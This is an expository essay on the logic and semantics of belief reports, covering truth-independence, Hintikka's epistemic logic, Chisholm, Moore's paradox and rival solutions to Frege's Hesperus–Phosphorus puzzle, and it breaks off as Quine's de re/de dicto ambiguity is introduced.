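# Belief reports and explanation by reasons: why "X believes that p" does not depend on whether p is true

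## What a belief report says and what it leaves open

A belief report is a sentence that states what someone believes, such as "Ann believes that the shop is open". People make such reports about each other, animals and computer programs. Logicians and philosophers began to study belief reports closely in the late nineteenth century because they have two properties that most sentences lack. The report about Ann can be true or false whether or not the shop is open. But its truth may depend on which name the speaker uses for the shop, since Ann may know the shop by one name and not another. Both properties carry over to explanations of what people do. If Ann walks to the shop and finds it closed, her belief that it was open still explains why she went.

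In the report, "Ann" names the believer, "believes" gives the attitude, and the words after "that", called the embedded clause, state what Ann believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* treats this pattern as standard and lists "hopes" and "knows" as other verbs that fit it. Some belief reports follow other patterns, such as "Jack believes everything Jill believes", which has no embedded clause. The embedded clause is a whole sentence that a speaker could utter alone to make a claim about the shop, but a speaker who utters the whole report makes a claim about Ann.

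### Truth-independence

Ann may believe that the shop is open or that it is closed, and either belief could be true or false.

| Is the shop open? | What Ann believes | How this can come about |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | That it is open | She saw the owner unlock the door |
| No | That it is open | She saw the owner unlock the door, but he has since gone home ill |
| Yes | That it is not open | She thinks today is Sunday, and it is Saturday |
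| No | That it is not open | She read the notice in the window |

The fact that Ann believes the shop is open does not settle whether it is, nor does the shop's being open settle what she believes. This truth-independence means that the truth value of "X believes that p", where p is any embedded clause, does not follow from the truth value of p, or vice versa. If Ann has no opinion, perhaps because she has never heard of the shop, the report "Ann believes that the shop is open" is false whether or not the shop is open.

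Unlike "believes", words like "not" and "and" form sentences whose truth values can be computed from the truth values of their parts. "The shop is not open" is true exactly when "the shop is open" is false, and "the shop is open and it is Saturday" is true exactly when both of its parts are. Even when the shop is open, "Ann believes that the shop is open" may be true because Ann has seen the owner unlock the door, or false because she has mistaken the day and thinks the shop is closed. The embedded clause is true in both cases, so its truth value alone does not determine whether the report is true.

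Some verbs fall in between. "Ann knows that the shop is open" and "Ann regrets that the shop is open" can be true only if the shop is open. Linguists call such verbs factive, meaning that a sentence with one of them implies its embedded clause. The clause does not imply the sentence, since the shop can be open without Ann's knowing or regretting it, so "knows" does not work like "not" or "and" either. Unlike a knowledge report, a belief report can still be true when its clause is false.

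The truth of any single report of the form "X believes that p" does not depend on whether p is true. Some philosophers argue that a creature must be right about most things to have beliefs at all. Even if so, any particular one of its beliefs may be false.

### Compatible worlds

Logicians have a definition of belief that makes this exact. It goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In a later passage that Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, reproduce, Hintikka assumed that whoever attributes an attitude to a person thereby divides all possible worlds into two classes, those in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it. A possible world, for this purpose, is a complete way things could be. The definition of belief then reads:

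X believes that p at a world w if and only if p is true at every world compatible with what X believes at w.

Suppose there are two worlds, Rain and Dry, and Rain is the actual one. Ann sits in an office without windows and completely trusts a forecast of dry weather, so Dry is the only world compatible with what she believes. The sentence "it is dry" is true at Dry, and therefore at every compatible world, so by the definition "Ann believes that it is dry" is true at Rain. Her belief is false, because "it is dry" is false at Rain. We evaluated the report by looking only at Dry, so the actual weather made no difference. Now suppose the forecast is correct and Dry is the actual world. Ann's state of mind is the same, so her compatible world is still Dry and the report is still true, but now her belief is true as well.

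Knowledge is defined in the same way, but using the worlds compatible with what X knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example with four worlds, in which Zoe's yard contains a hen, a dog, both or neither. In fact it contains only the hen. The hen always clucks, the dog never barks, and Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. Hearing the hen rules out the two worlds without one, leaving the world with the hen alone and the world with both animals. Both of these contain a hen but only one contains a dog, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but does not know that there is a dog.

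Zoe's actual world is among the worlds compatible with what she knows. This holds for all knowledge, because nothing a person knows can be false, so the way things are cannot conflict with it. Logicians call this condition reflexivity, and it makes "knows" factive. If p is true at every compatible world, and the actual world is one of them, then p is actually true. Without reflexivity, a world could fail to be among its own compatible worlds. If p were true everywhere except at that world, X would "know" p there even though p was false. Belief does not require reflexivity, as Ann's case shows, since Rain was not among the worlds compatible with her belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka treats this as the defining difference between knowledge and belief.

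A true belief is not necessarily knowledge. Suppose Zoe knows there is a hen in her yard, and she believes a neighbour who tells her he has just let his dog in. The only world compatible with her beliefs is then the one with both animals. Her belief that there is a dog is false if the neighbour was joking, and true if he was guessing and happened to be right. In both cases, the world with only the hen is still compatible with what she knows. A full model therefore needs two sets of worlds for each person, one for knowledge and one for belief.

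Such a model loses truth-independence if it combines four principles, each of which has some appeal: (1) people who do not know something know that they do not know it; (2) people believe whatever they know; (3) nobody believes both a sentence and its denial; and (4) whoever believes something believes that she knows it. Suppose Ann believes that the shop is open. By (4), she believes that she knows it. If she did not know it, then by (1) she would know that she did not know it, and by (2) she would believe that she did not know it. She would then believe both that she knows it and that she does not, which (3) rules out. So Ann does know that the shop is open, which means that it is open. The same argument works for any belief, so nobody in the model is ever mistaken.

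The logicians Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this collapse of belief into knowledge in 1986, and Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four principles prevents it. The obvious one to give up is the principle that people always know when they do not know something. A person with a false belief typically thinks she knows, so she does not realize that she doesn't. Hintikka also rejected that principle, for his own reasons.

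A worse fault is that the definition makes believers far too good at logic. If q follows logically from p, then q is true at every world where p is true. So if p is true at every world compatible with Ann's beliefs, q is too, and by the definition Ann believes q. She would believe every logical consequence of her beliefs, however remote, and every theorem of logic. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Hintikka recognized it in 1962, when he noted that a person may fail to see that one statement entails another, particularly if both are complicated. In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989), he granted that the assumption of omniscience is obviously mistaken and that it seems to be a grave objection to the whole approach.

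For mathematical claims, the possible-worlds definition makes belief depend on truth. A true equation is true at every possible world, so the definition implies that everyone believes it. It also implies that nobody with consistent beliefs could believe a false equation, since a false equation is true at no possible world. But a pupil who thinks that 7 times 8 is 54 does believe a false equation.

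Hintikka first replied by changing the vocabulary. He said that someone who knows the axioms of a theory but misses a distant theorem is not irrational, and that "inconsistent" is too harsh a word for her. Instead, he called the denial of the theorem "indefensible". Critics objected that this treats a limit of the person's reasoning as a fault in the proposition. Later proposals changed the logic. One of them, which Hintikka took up in the 1970s, allows "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the person has not detected. A world where 7 times 8 is 54 can then be compatible with what the pupil believes, but someone must explain which impossible worlds to allow. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern (1987) instead distinguished what a person knows implicitly, which the old definition still describes, from what she knows explicitly, which also requires her to be aware of the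 sentence. If belief is treated the same way, Ann no longer has to explicitly believe consequences she has never thought about. This does not help with the pupil, who is aware of his equation but does not believe it even implicitly, in the old definition's sense. The original definition works well enough for beliefs about things that could have been otherwise, such as shops and weather.

### Chisholm's marks

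In 1874, Franz Brentano claimed that every mental state is directed at an object, that this object need not exist, and that nothing merely physical is directed at an object in this way. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), restated this as a claim about sentences, including belief reports. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, and James can believe that there are tigers in India even if there are none there. But Diogenes could not sit in his tub without a tub, and James cannot shoot a tiger unless there is one to shoot.

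From such pairs Chisholm drew three marks, any one of which makes a sentence "intentional" in his sense. One is that the sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that there is, or that there is not, anything the name or description applies to. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" has this mark. Another is truth-independence in the direction from the report to the clause: the sentence contains an embedded clause, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true or that it is false.

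Chisholm also tested the denial of a sentence, because the affirmative form alone does not distinguish belief reports from statements about ability. "He is able to visit India" does not imply that the man will go, just as a belief report does not imply that the belief is true. But "he is not able to visit India" does imply that he does not go, so "able" fails the test. "James does not believe that there are tigers in India" passes because it does not imply either that there are tigers in India or that there are none.

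The remaining mark is failure of substitution. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people in 1944 did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. A place in a sentence is an opaque context if replacing a term there with another term for the same thing can change the truth value of the whole sentence, and a transparent context if it never does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional attitude statements* (1998) describes opacity as an apparent violation of Leibniz's law, by which anything true of an object is true of it under any name. Philosophers disagree about how to explain the violation away.

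Chisholm used the marks to defend Brentano. He held that we can describe everything non-mental without intentional sentences, but that describing minds requires either intentional sentences or special terms that have no use elsewhere. Someone may say that a cash register "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12, but we can easily replace this with a sentence about which keys produce which slip. To see whether the same could be done for people, Chisholm examined several definitions of belief, or of notions close to it, in terms of behaviour and bodily states. Most of these definitions fail in cases where the person is mistaken.

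Rudolf Carnap proposed, roughly, that the meaning of a word for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, once mistakes a fox for a dog and is willing to call it "Hund". The fox then meets the condition, so by this definition "Hund" does not mean dog for Karl. One might amend the definition to require only that things meet the condition more often than not. But suppose Karl believes in unicorns and has thought he saw one only once, when he was looking at a horse. By the amended definition, the horse is a unicorn in Karl's sense of the word. Requiring that Karl believe the thing meets the condition does work, but only because it uses the word "believe", so the resulting definition cannot be used to define belief.

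Expectation looked more promising to Chisholm, but it runs into the same difficulty. Suppose we define Jones's expecting to meet his aunt at the station as his being in a bodily state that meeting her would fulfil and missing her would disrupt. Jones may meet his aunt and take her for someone else, or meet someone else and take her for his aunt, and then the fulfilment comes at the wrong time or not at all. To exclude these cases, the definition has to mention who Jones takes the woman to be. Chisholm did not claim to have proved that no definition could succeed. He allowed that some simple expectancies of infants and animals might be definable without intentional terms, and said that until someone had defined belief in this way there was "some justification" for siding with Brentano. The examples support this modest conclusion. They also show how truth-independence causes the difficulty,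 because a definition that ties a belief to what makes it true cannot cover cases where the belief is false.

### Opacity is a separate property

Truth-independence and opacity often occur together, but they are distinct properties, and knowledge reports have only opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline", which implies that Cicero did denounce Catiline. But Tom may not know that Tully denounced Catiline, even though Tully is Cicero. So "knows" is factive, and its embedded clause is still opaque. The entry objects to Chisholm that knowledge reports have only one of his three marks, the failure of substitution. This objection has force against anyone who requires all three marks, but Chisholm required only one, and "know" was his own example of a verb that has only the substitution mark.

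A belief report can also be truth-independent while containing a transparent place. Take "Venus is believed by Ann to be a star". The sentence can be true even though Venus is a planet, so it is truth-independent. But the speaker uses "Venus" to tell the audience which object Ann's belief is about, and takes no position on what Ann would call it. Replacing "Venus" with "the second planet from the Sun" doesn't change the truth value, even if Ann would object to the wording, so the place is transparent. Pronouns often have this effect in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes in its discussion of attitude reports that if Jane points at Clark Kent and says that Lois believes that he is strong, she need not be suggesting anything about how Lois thinks of him.

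Two technical words that differ by one letter add to the confusion. Intentionality, with a t, was Brentano's subject, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as its closest synonym. Beliefs, wishes and a picture of a dog all have it. Intensionality, with an s, is a property of sentences. A sentence is intensional if the rules for ordinary "extensional" sentences fail for it, such as the rule that terms for the same thing are interchangeable. Another of these rules allows the step from "a is F" to "something is F". That rule can also fail for belief reports, since "John believes that angels have wings" does not imply that there are things which John believes to have wings. Neither word has any special connection with intending to do something.

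Chisholm in effect proposed to detect intentionality by means of intensionality, but this test is unreliable in both directions. A report of a mental state that is about something can be transparent. If someone saw the French writer Romain Gary, then she saw Émile Ajar, whether or not she knew that Ajar was Gary under another name. Sentences that concern nobody's state of mind can also be opaque. "Giorgione was so called because of his size" is true and "Barbarelli was so called because of his size" is false, though Giorgione was Barbarelli. Similarly, a compass needle carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where polar bears live, even if they happen to live there, because no law of nature connects the two.

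Truth-independence is not unique to reports about minds either. "According to the timetable, the train leaves at noon" may be true whether or not the train leaves at noon, and a timetable has no mind. Chisholm would answer that printed marks have meaning only because people use them to express what they think. This is plausible for timetables, but in giving this answer he would concede that the form of a sentence does not settle whether it is about something mental. Niel, in *Intencionalidade e Compromisso Lógico-Linguístico*, goes further and objects to the whole strategy of interpreting mental concepts through semantic ones. It is safer to use logical features such as truth-independence only to describe how reports behave, since they do not determine what sort of state a believer must be in for a report to be true.

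### Beliefs about belief

The verb "believes" leaves open whether the clause after it is true, but with some clauses the report settles the question. If Ann believes that she has at least one belief, she is right, because that belief is itself one. If she believes that nobody has any beliefs, she is wrong, because she has that one. The clause still does not imply the report, since Ann can have many beliefs without ever having considered whether she has any. A clause that could not be false also follows from any belief report, but only trivially, because on the usual understanding of "follows", a sentence like "2 + 2 = 4" follows from every sentence. These exceptions do not give us a general rule for inferring p from "X believes that p", or the reverse.

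Speakers' reports of their own present beliefs are a stranger case. The English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that there is something absurd in asserting "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining". Medieval logicians often started from a similar observation. The encyclopedia article *Moore's paradox* traces the name to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought the paradox was Moore's most important contribution to philosophy. It is a paradox because the sentence is consistent and can be true. It was true of Ann when she was in her office, expecting the dry weather that had been forecast, while it rained outside. A colleague could have said "it is raining, but Ann does not believe it", and Ann herself can say the next day that it was raining and she did not believe it. The absurdity arises only when the report is in both the first person and the present tense.

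Part of the explanation is that nobody can believe such a sentence and be right. Suppose Ann believes that it is raining and that she does not believe that it is raining. Then she believes that it is raining, so the second half of what she believes is false. Hintikka's logic of belief gives a stronger result because it includes the principle that whoever believes something also believes that she believes it. Under that principle, Ann would believe both that she believes it is raining and that she does not, so her beliefs would contradict each other. Wolfgang Lenzen has raised objections to the principle, but the weaker result does not depend on it.

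This explains what is wrong with believing the sentence, but Moore's example was about asserting it. The two are connected because people who assert something ordinarily present themselves as believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* takes Moore's sentence as one reason to think that the connection between assertion and belief is closer than a statistical correlation. If there were only a correlation, a speaker who asserted that it was raining and added that she did not believe it would be telling her audience that she was an unusual case. Instead, the audience hears her take back in the second half of the sentence what she put forward in the first.

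## The morning star and the evening star: why names for one thing cannot always be exchanged

Venus appears after sunset in some months and before sunrise in others. Someone who does not know that it is a single planet may take it for two stars, and call the evening star Hesperus and the morning star Phosphorus. Suppose an ancient astronomer makes this mistake. The following argument then seems to lead from two truths to a falsehood:

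1. Hesperus is Phosphorus.
2. The astronomer believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening.
3. Therefore, the astronomer believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening.

The astronomer would deny that Phosphorus is visible in the evening, since he thinks it appears only before dawn. If the conclusion were true, he would believe both that Phosphorus is visible in the evening and that it is not. But he is not being illogical, and he could not discover his mistake by thinking harder. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this problem in 1892, and philosophers still disagree about whether and where the argument goes wrong.

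The argument uses the rule that terms for the same thing are interchangeable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, the rule applies only if both terms refer to things, each keeps the same meaning throughout, and the replacement does not change the meaning of the rest of the sentence. Suppose the man behind Fred is also the man in front of Bill, and the man behind Fred saw him leave. It does not follow that the man in front of Bill saw him leave, because "him" now refers to Bill instead of Fred. Most theories of belief reports hold that the argument about the astronomer misuses the rule in a similar way.

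The astronomer does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, which explains why he does not draw the conclusion himself. It does not explain why the argument fails, because the argument is ours and has no premise about what he knows. The same rule would also let us prove that he does know it. He knows that Hesperus is Hesperus, so if we replace the second "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus", we can conclude that he knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

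### Frege: the words change their reference

Frege distinguished an expression's reference, what it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents what it stands for. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both refer to Venus, but they have different senses, which we might put as "the brightest star in the evening sky" and "the brightest star in the morning sky". This difference explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news to someone who already knows that Hesperus is Hesperus. In a passage that a University of Vermont handout reproduces, Frege counts the discovery that the same sun rises every morning among the most consequential in astronomy.

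Frege applied the distinction to whole sentences too. The sense of a sentence is the thought it expresses, which philosophers now call a proposition, and its reference is its truth value. The truth value of a sentence depends only on the references of its parts. This causes trouble for belief reports, because if the embedded clause contributed its usual reference to the report, it would contribute only a truth value. "Hesperus is visible in the evening" and "Phosphorus is visible in the evening" are both true, so the two reports about the astronomer would have to be both true or both false. He would also believe every truth if he believed any, so truth-independence would fail.

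Frege proposed that words after a verb like "believes" refer to their usual senses. The embedded clause then refers to a thought, which is a more natural thing to believe than a truth value. The two reports relate the astronomer to different thoughts, so one can be true and the other false. On this theory the argument equivocates, because "Hesperus" refers to a planet in the first premise and to a way of thinking of that planet in the second. The rule therefore does not apply.

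One objection concerns belief reports inside other belief reports, such as "Beth believes that the astronomer believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening". For Frege, "Hesperus" in the simple report about the astronomer refers to its usual sense, and a word refers to something only by expressing a sense that presents it. So in the simple report "Hesperus" must express a further sense, one that presents the usual sense rather than Venus. In the report about Beth, the name refers to this further sense and must express yet another sense that presents it. Every additional "believes that" adds a level, and it is hard to say what the higher senses are. The American philosopher Donald Davidson added that Frege gives no rule for working out what a word refers to at one level from what it refers to at the level below. Without such a rule, Davidson argued in *On Saying That* (1968), we have no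 account of how people with finite minds understand these sentences.

A defender of Frege can stop at two levels, so that "Hesperus" refers to its usual sense no matter how many verbs like "believes" come before it. Davidson took this idea from Rudolf Carnap and agreed that a theory built on it might do everything he had asked. He rejected it because he doubted that senses are definite enough to be the objects of belief. Suppose a man says that there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator, that it is roundish with a wrinkled skin and costs a dime, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast. At some point we do better to report him as saying that there is an orange in the refrigerator. But there is no exact point at which he stops having strange beliefs about hippopotamuses and starts using the word differently. Davidson, following W. V. Quine, held that often nothing could settle which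 he is doing, even in principle.

Another objection is that names in belief reports do not seem to lose their ordinary reference. Davidson said that if we could recover our "pre-Fregean semantic innocence", we would find it incredible that "the earth" means something different after "Galileo said that". The behavior of pronouns is evidence for his view. In "the astronomer believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening, and it is a planet", "it" refers to Venus and seems to get this reference from "Hesperus". If "Hesperus" referred to a sense there, "it" would too, and the speaker would be calling a sense a planet.

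The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies from Frege's followers. David Kaplan introduced a relation between a sense and the thing it determines, which can link a pronoun to a name in the report even if the two words do not refer to the same thing. The other reply keeps the senses but gives up the change of reference. "Hesperus" always refers to Venus, but the verb "believes" is also sensitive to the name's sense. The "so called" in "Giorgione was so called because of his size" works similarly, since it depends on which name comes before it, while the name still refers to the painter. This second reply seems better because it keeps Frege's explanation of the astronomer's mistake without the change of reference that people find incredible.

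Both versions still have difficulty with reports that use words like "I". If Bob Smith says "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", he does not mean that Alice thinks of him in the way he thinks of himself. Frege's followers can say that she only has to think of him in some suitably related way, but they then have to say which ways count, and this has proved hard.

### Russell: names as hidden descriptions

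Bertrand Russell thought that a person can have a genuine name only for something she could not fail to recognize. Venus does not qualify, since the astronomer sees it in the evening and again in the morning without realizing it is the same thing. Russell allowed genuine names for very little, perhaps only "this" for a present sensation and "I" for oneself. The astronomer must therefore think about Hesperus through a description, such as "the brightest star in the evening sky". Philosophers usually take Russell to have held that ordinary names are abbreviated descriptions. But there is some evidence that he meant this only as an account of people's thoughts, and that he took the public meaning of a name to be just the thing it names.

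Descriptions, on Russell's theory, do not refer to things in the way that names do. "The dog barked" works like "no dog barked", and nobody would look for an animal that "no dog" refers to. It says that there is exactly one dog (in the situation under discussion) and that it barked. A belief report containing a description can therefore mean two things, depending on whether the description falls inside or outside the scope of "believes":

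- Narrow scope: the astronomer believes that exactly one thing is the brightest star in the evening sky, and that it is visible in the evening.
- Wide scope: exactly one thing is the brightest star in the evening sky, and the astronomer believes of that thing that it is visible in the evening.

If both reports have wide scope, the argument is valid and its conclusion is true. The astronomer believes, of the thing that is in fact the brightest star in the morning sky, that it is visible in the evening. Quine doubted that reports of this kind make clear sense. If both reports have narrow scope, the conclusion does not follow, because "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is no longer a statement with a name on each side and the rule does not apply. So Russell can explain why the conclusion seems false and why someone might insist that it is true.

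The choice of description causes a problem even in this simple case. If the description has narrow scope, the report about Hesperus attributes to the astronomer the trivial belief that the brightest star in the evening sky is visible in the evening.

Saul Kripke raised deeper objections in 1972, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents using the name "Aristotle". Suppose the name means "the pupil of Plato who tutored Alexander and wrote the *Nicomachean Ethics*". Then it would be impossible for Aristotle not to have tutored Alexander, and we would need no historical evidence that he did. But he could have died young, and we do need the evidence. Now suppose someone claims to have found documents showing that Aristotle never studied with Plato or taught Alexander, and that he stole the *Ethics* from a man he murdered. The claim may be absurd, but we understand it as a claim about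 Aristotle. If the description determined whom the name refers to, the claim would not make sense.

A defender of descriptions can answer the point about dying young by choosing a description that picks out the same person in all possible circumstances, but this does not help with the stolen book. She might then say that the description only has to capture what the believer has in mind, and that public names can get their reference in some other way. This reply is reasonable when the report is about one astronomer. But we also say things like "many people believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening", and those people may have no description in common. Frege's theory has the same problem if different people attach different senses to a name.

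### Davidson: two sentences instead of one

Davidson wanted to explain how people understand belief reports while holding that the words in them keep their ordinary reference. He began with reports of speech. Infinitely many sentences can follow "Galileo said that", so we must understand each report by understanding the words in it. But if those words have their usual roles, we should be able to exchange terms for the same thing without changing whether the report is true, and we cannot always do this.

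He considered the proposal that "Galileo said that the earth moves" means that Galileo spoke a sentence which meant in his mouth what "The earth moves" now means in mine. He thought this nearly right. Its flaw is that I put the words "The earth moves" in quotation marks, so I only mention them and do not say anything about the earth. Davidson's remedy was for me to say the words outright and then point to what I have said:

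The earth moves. Galileo said that.

The second sentence is true if Galileo once said something with the same content as my last utterance, which makes the two of us "samesayers". Reversing the order gives "Galileo said that. The earth moves." Dropping the first full stop gives the ordinary English report. Davidson cited the *Oxford English Dictionary*, according to which the "that" in such sentences developed from the "that" we use for pointing.

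Lepore and Loewer (1989), in *You Can Say That Again*, extended this account to belief. Stephen Schiffer had objected that many beliefs never match anything anyone says. Lepore and Loewer replied that a belief is a brain state, which can have the same content as an utterance. On their version, the second premise about the astronomer becomes "The astronomer has a belief with the same content as this. Hesperus is visible in the evening." Only the first sentence has to be true for the report to be true, and it does not contain the name "Hesperus", so the rule about replacing names does not apply to it. Replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" in the second sentence changes what "this" points to, and so may make a true report false. Davidson's account also explains truth-independence, because the speaker who utters "Hesperus is visible in the evening" is displaying a content and need not be asserting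 it.

Many critics have objected that Davidson's account makes good arguments invalid. If Galileo said that the earth moves, and the earth does move, then Galileo said something true. On Davidson's account, this does not follow from the form of the sentences, because "Galileo said that" has no logical connection with "The earth moves". Even inferring "Galileo said that the earth moves" from itself is invalid, because each "that" refers to a different utterance.

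Lepore and Loewer reply that these arguments each leave out a premise that every English speaker knows. The first argument needs the premise that my utterance of "The earth moves" is true if and only if the earth moves. The second needs the premise that my two utterances have the same content, and that whatever has the same content as one has the same content as the other. The arguments seem valid because people supply these premises without noticing. Lepore and Loewer also point out that rival theories make too many arguments valid. Theories based on possible worlds, for example, do this because they imply logical omniscience. The reply works well for the argument about saying something true, but it is harder to accept that we need an extra premise to get from a sentence to itself.

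In *What Galileo Said*, Biro (2021) raises a different problem, about tense. In ordinary English, the tense of a reported verb adjusts to the verb that introduces it. If the astronomer says "Hesperus is visible", we may later report that he said that Hesperus was visible. Davidson's version puts what was said in a separate sentence, where the verb has no introducing verb to adjust to. Biro argues that this version therefore misreports the speaker.

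Davidson's account also leaves open whether the astronomer believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening. On this account, the answer depends on whether the astronomer's belief has the same content as my utterance of "Phosphorus is visible in the evening". Davidson left this relation, samesaying, unanalysed, and Lepore and Loewer think it may be impossible to define. The account explains why we can't rely on the rule here, but not why the conclusion is false.

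### Direct reference: the conclusion is true

Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames accept the argument. They hold that an ordinary name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence expresses. "Hesperus is visible in the evening" and "Phosphorus is visible in the evening" therefore express the same proposition, which contains Venus itself. The astronomer believes that proposition, so both reports about him are true.

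They explain why the report about Phosphorus seems false by distinguishing what a sentence literally means from what a speaker conveys by uttering it. If I know that John never drinks and I say "John is sober today", I say something true but suggest that he is drunk on other days. Similarly, someone who says that the astronomer believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening suggests that the astronomer would accept the sentence "Phosphorus is visible in the evening". That suggestion is false, so people mistakenly think the report is false.

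The theory also needs a new account of irrationality, because it implies that the astronomer believes a proposition and its denial. Its defenders use John Perry's distinction between what someone believes and how he believes it. The astronomer believes that Venus is visible in the evening by being in a state he would express with "Hesperus", and disbelieves it by being in a state he would express with "Phosphorus". On this account, a person is irrational only if he believes a proposition and its denial in the same way.

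The most serious difficulty is that people act differently depending on which name they have in mind. Heck's *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* illustrates this with Superman, who works at a newspaper under the name Clark Kent. His colleague Lois Lane does not know that Clark is Superman. She is on the phone to Clark, who she knows is at a school board meeting, when another colleague tells her that someone has seen Superman there. She has always wanted to interview Superman, so she hangs up and rushes out. The obvious explanation is that she has just come to believe that Superman is at the meeting. But if the direct-reference theory is right, it was already true to say that she believed this, since she believed that Clark was there.

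Heck argues against explaining Lois's behaviour by some other new belief, such as that the man who can save the city is at the meeting. Lois has known for years that Superman is that man, so if she already believed that Superman was at the meeting, she could have worked out before her colleague came in that the man who can save the city was there.

Salmon and Soames accept that Lois's state of mind changed. They agree that there are two ways of believing the same proposition and that only one of them makes her rush out, but they think the word "believes" does not distinguish these ways. In their view, when we say "she rushed out because she came to believe that Superman was there", we also convey which state she is in, and this makes the explanation a good one. For this reply to work, they need to explain how we convey it. On H. P. Grice's standard theory of what speakers suggest without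 saying, a hearer works out the suggestion from what the speaker has literally said. The hearer would then have to realize, at some level, that the reports about Superman and Clark literally mean the same thing, and most people would deny that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a different mechanism, in which people fail to separate what someone believes from the state she is in, and so convey both without noticing.

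Jennifer Saul gave the theory some indirect support in 1997. She noticed that exchanging two names for the same thing can make a sentence sound wrong even when the sentence is not about anyone's beliefs. "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out" sounds right, but "Superman went into the phone booth, and Superman came out" does not. Since both names refer to the same man, it is hard to see how one sentence could be true and the other false. We would naturally say that they differ only in what they suggest, and Saul asked why we should not say the same about belief reports.

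Heck answers that the two cases rest on different evidence. The only evidence about the phone booth is that people say one sentence and not the other. For belief reports, we also have an argument from behaviour. Ordinary people expect Lois to act differently depending on which belief she has, even when they know that Clark is Superman, so they must have a way to distinguish the two beliefs. A defender of direct reference therefore has to explain more than a feeling about sentences. The argument does not prove that the distinction is part of the meaning of "believes", and Heck allows that an everyday word may not match the mental states that psychology needs.

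Schiffer raises a further objection about people who know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Most readers believe that the astronomer believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening, and also believe that he does not believe that Phosphorus is. If the names are interchangeable, these readers believe a proposition and its denial. The astronomer could do so rationally because he thought of Venus in two ways and did not know that he was thinking of the same planet. The readers do know this, so their beliefs cannot be defended as rational in the same way.

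### Letting context supply the way of thinking

Mark Crimmins and John Perry proposed in 1989 that the report about Phosphorus is false even though names contribute only their bearers. They held that a speaker who reports a belief tacitly refers to a way of thinking. In the report about Hesperus, the speaker says that the astronomer believes a certain proposition about Venus in his evening-star way, which is true. In the report about Phosphorus, the speaker says that he believes the same proposition in his morning-star way, which is false. The rule fails because changing the name also changes the way of thinking the speaker refers to, much as changing "the man behind Fred" changed who "him" was. Context determines which way of thinking that is, so the theory can also explain Bob Smith's remark about Alice. When he says "I", he need not be referring to a first-person way of thinking.

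Critics object that no word in a belief report stands for the believer's way of thinking about the object. If a sentence's meaning can include things that none of its words contribute, it is unclear what limits that meaning. In the right setting I might use "2 + 2 = 4" to let you know that I am going to the store, but the sentence does not mean that I am.

Mark Richard avoided this objection in 1990 by attributing the dependence on context to the verb "believes", which he held expresses different relations on different occasions, just as "I" refers to different people. On his account, a report is true if its embedded clause is an acceptable translation of something in the believer's mind, and which translations are acceptable depends on the conversation. In most conversations about the astronomer, "Phosphorus" may translate only thoughts he would express with "Phosphorus", so the conclusion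 is false. If we only wanted to know which planet he was talking about, we might accept a looser translation and count the conclusion as true.

Richard's theory has a problem when the speaker is the one who is confused. Suppose Lois points at a picture of the criminal Lex Luthor and says, "Superman believes that he is evil," meaning that Superman knows Luthor by sight. She then says, "Clark Kent believes that he is evil," meaning that Clark has read about Luthor in the newspapers. Since Superman is Clark Kent, she has placed two requirements on how the same words may translate one man's thoughts, and no translation meets both. Everything she says about his beliefs in those words therefore comes out false, even that he believes Luthor is self-identical. Richard replied that in such cases a report is true if it is true on every way of resolving the conflict. Michael Nelson has argued that some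 true reports still come out false under this rule.

### What the astronomer does

Suppose Venus is rising before the sun this month. A visitor asks the astronomer to show him Phosphorus, and the astronomer wakes him before dawn. If the visitor had asked for Hesperus, the astronomer would have told him to come back in a few months. We can explain both responses by saying he believes that Phosphorus is visible this month and that Hesperus is not. Saying only that he believes of Venus that it is visible this month would not explain them, because he also believes of Venus that it is not.

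Any theory of belief reports must therefore account for how the believer thinks of the object. Frege treats this information as part of what the embedded clause refers to, while Salmon and Soames treat it as part of what the speaker conveys. How much of it a report must include depends on what we want to explain. Someone asking which planet appears in the astronomer's charts only needs to hear that it is Venus, but the visitor needs to know which name to use.

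## Ralph's spy and Pierre's London: whom a belief is about and what assent shows

Someone who says "I want a sloop" may have her eye on a particular boat in the harbour, or she may just be tired of not having one. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, used this example to introduce an ambiguity that also affects belief reports. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either of two things:

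- Ralph believes that (∃x)(x is a spy).
- (∃x)(Ralph believes that x is a spy).

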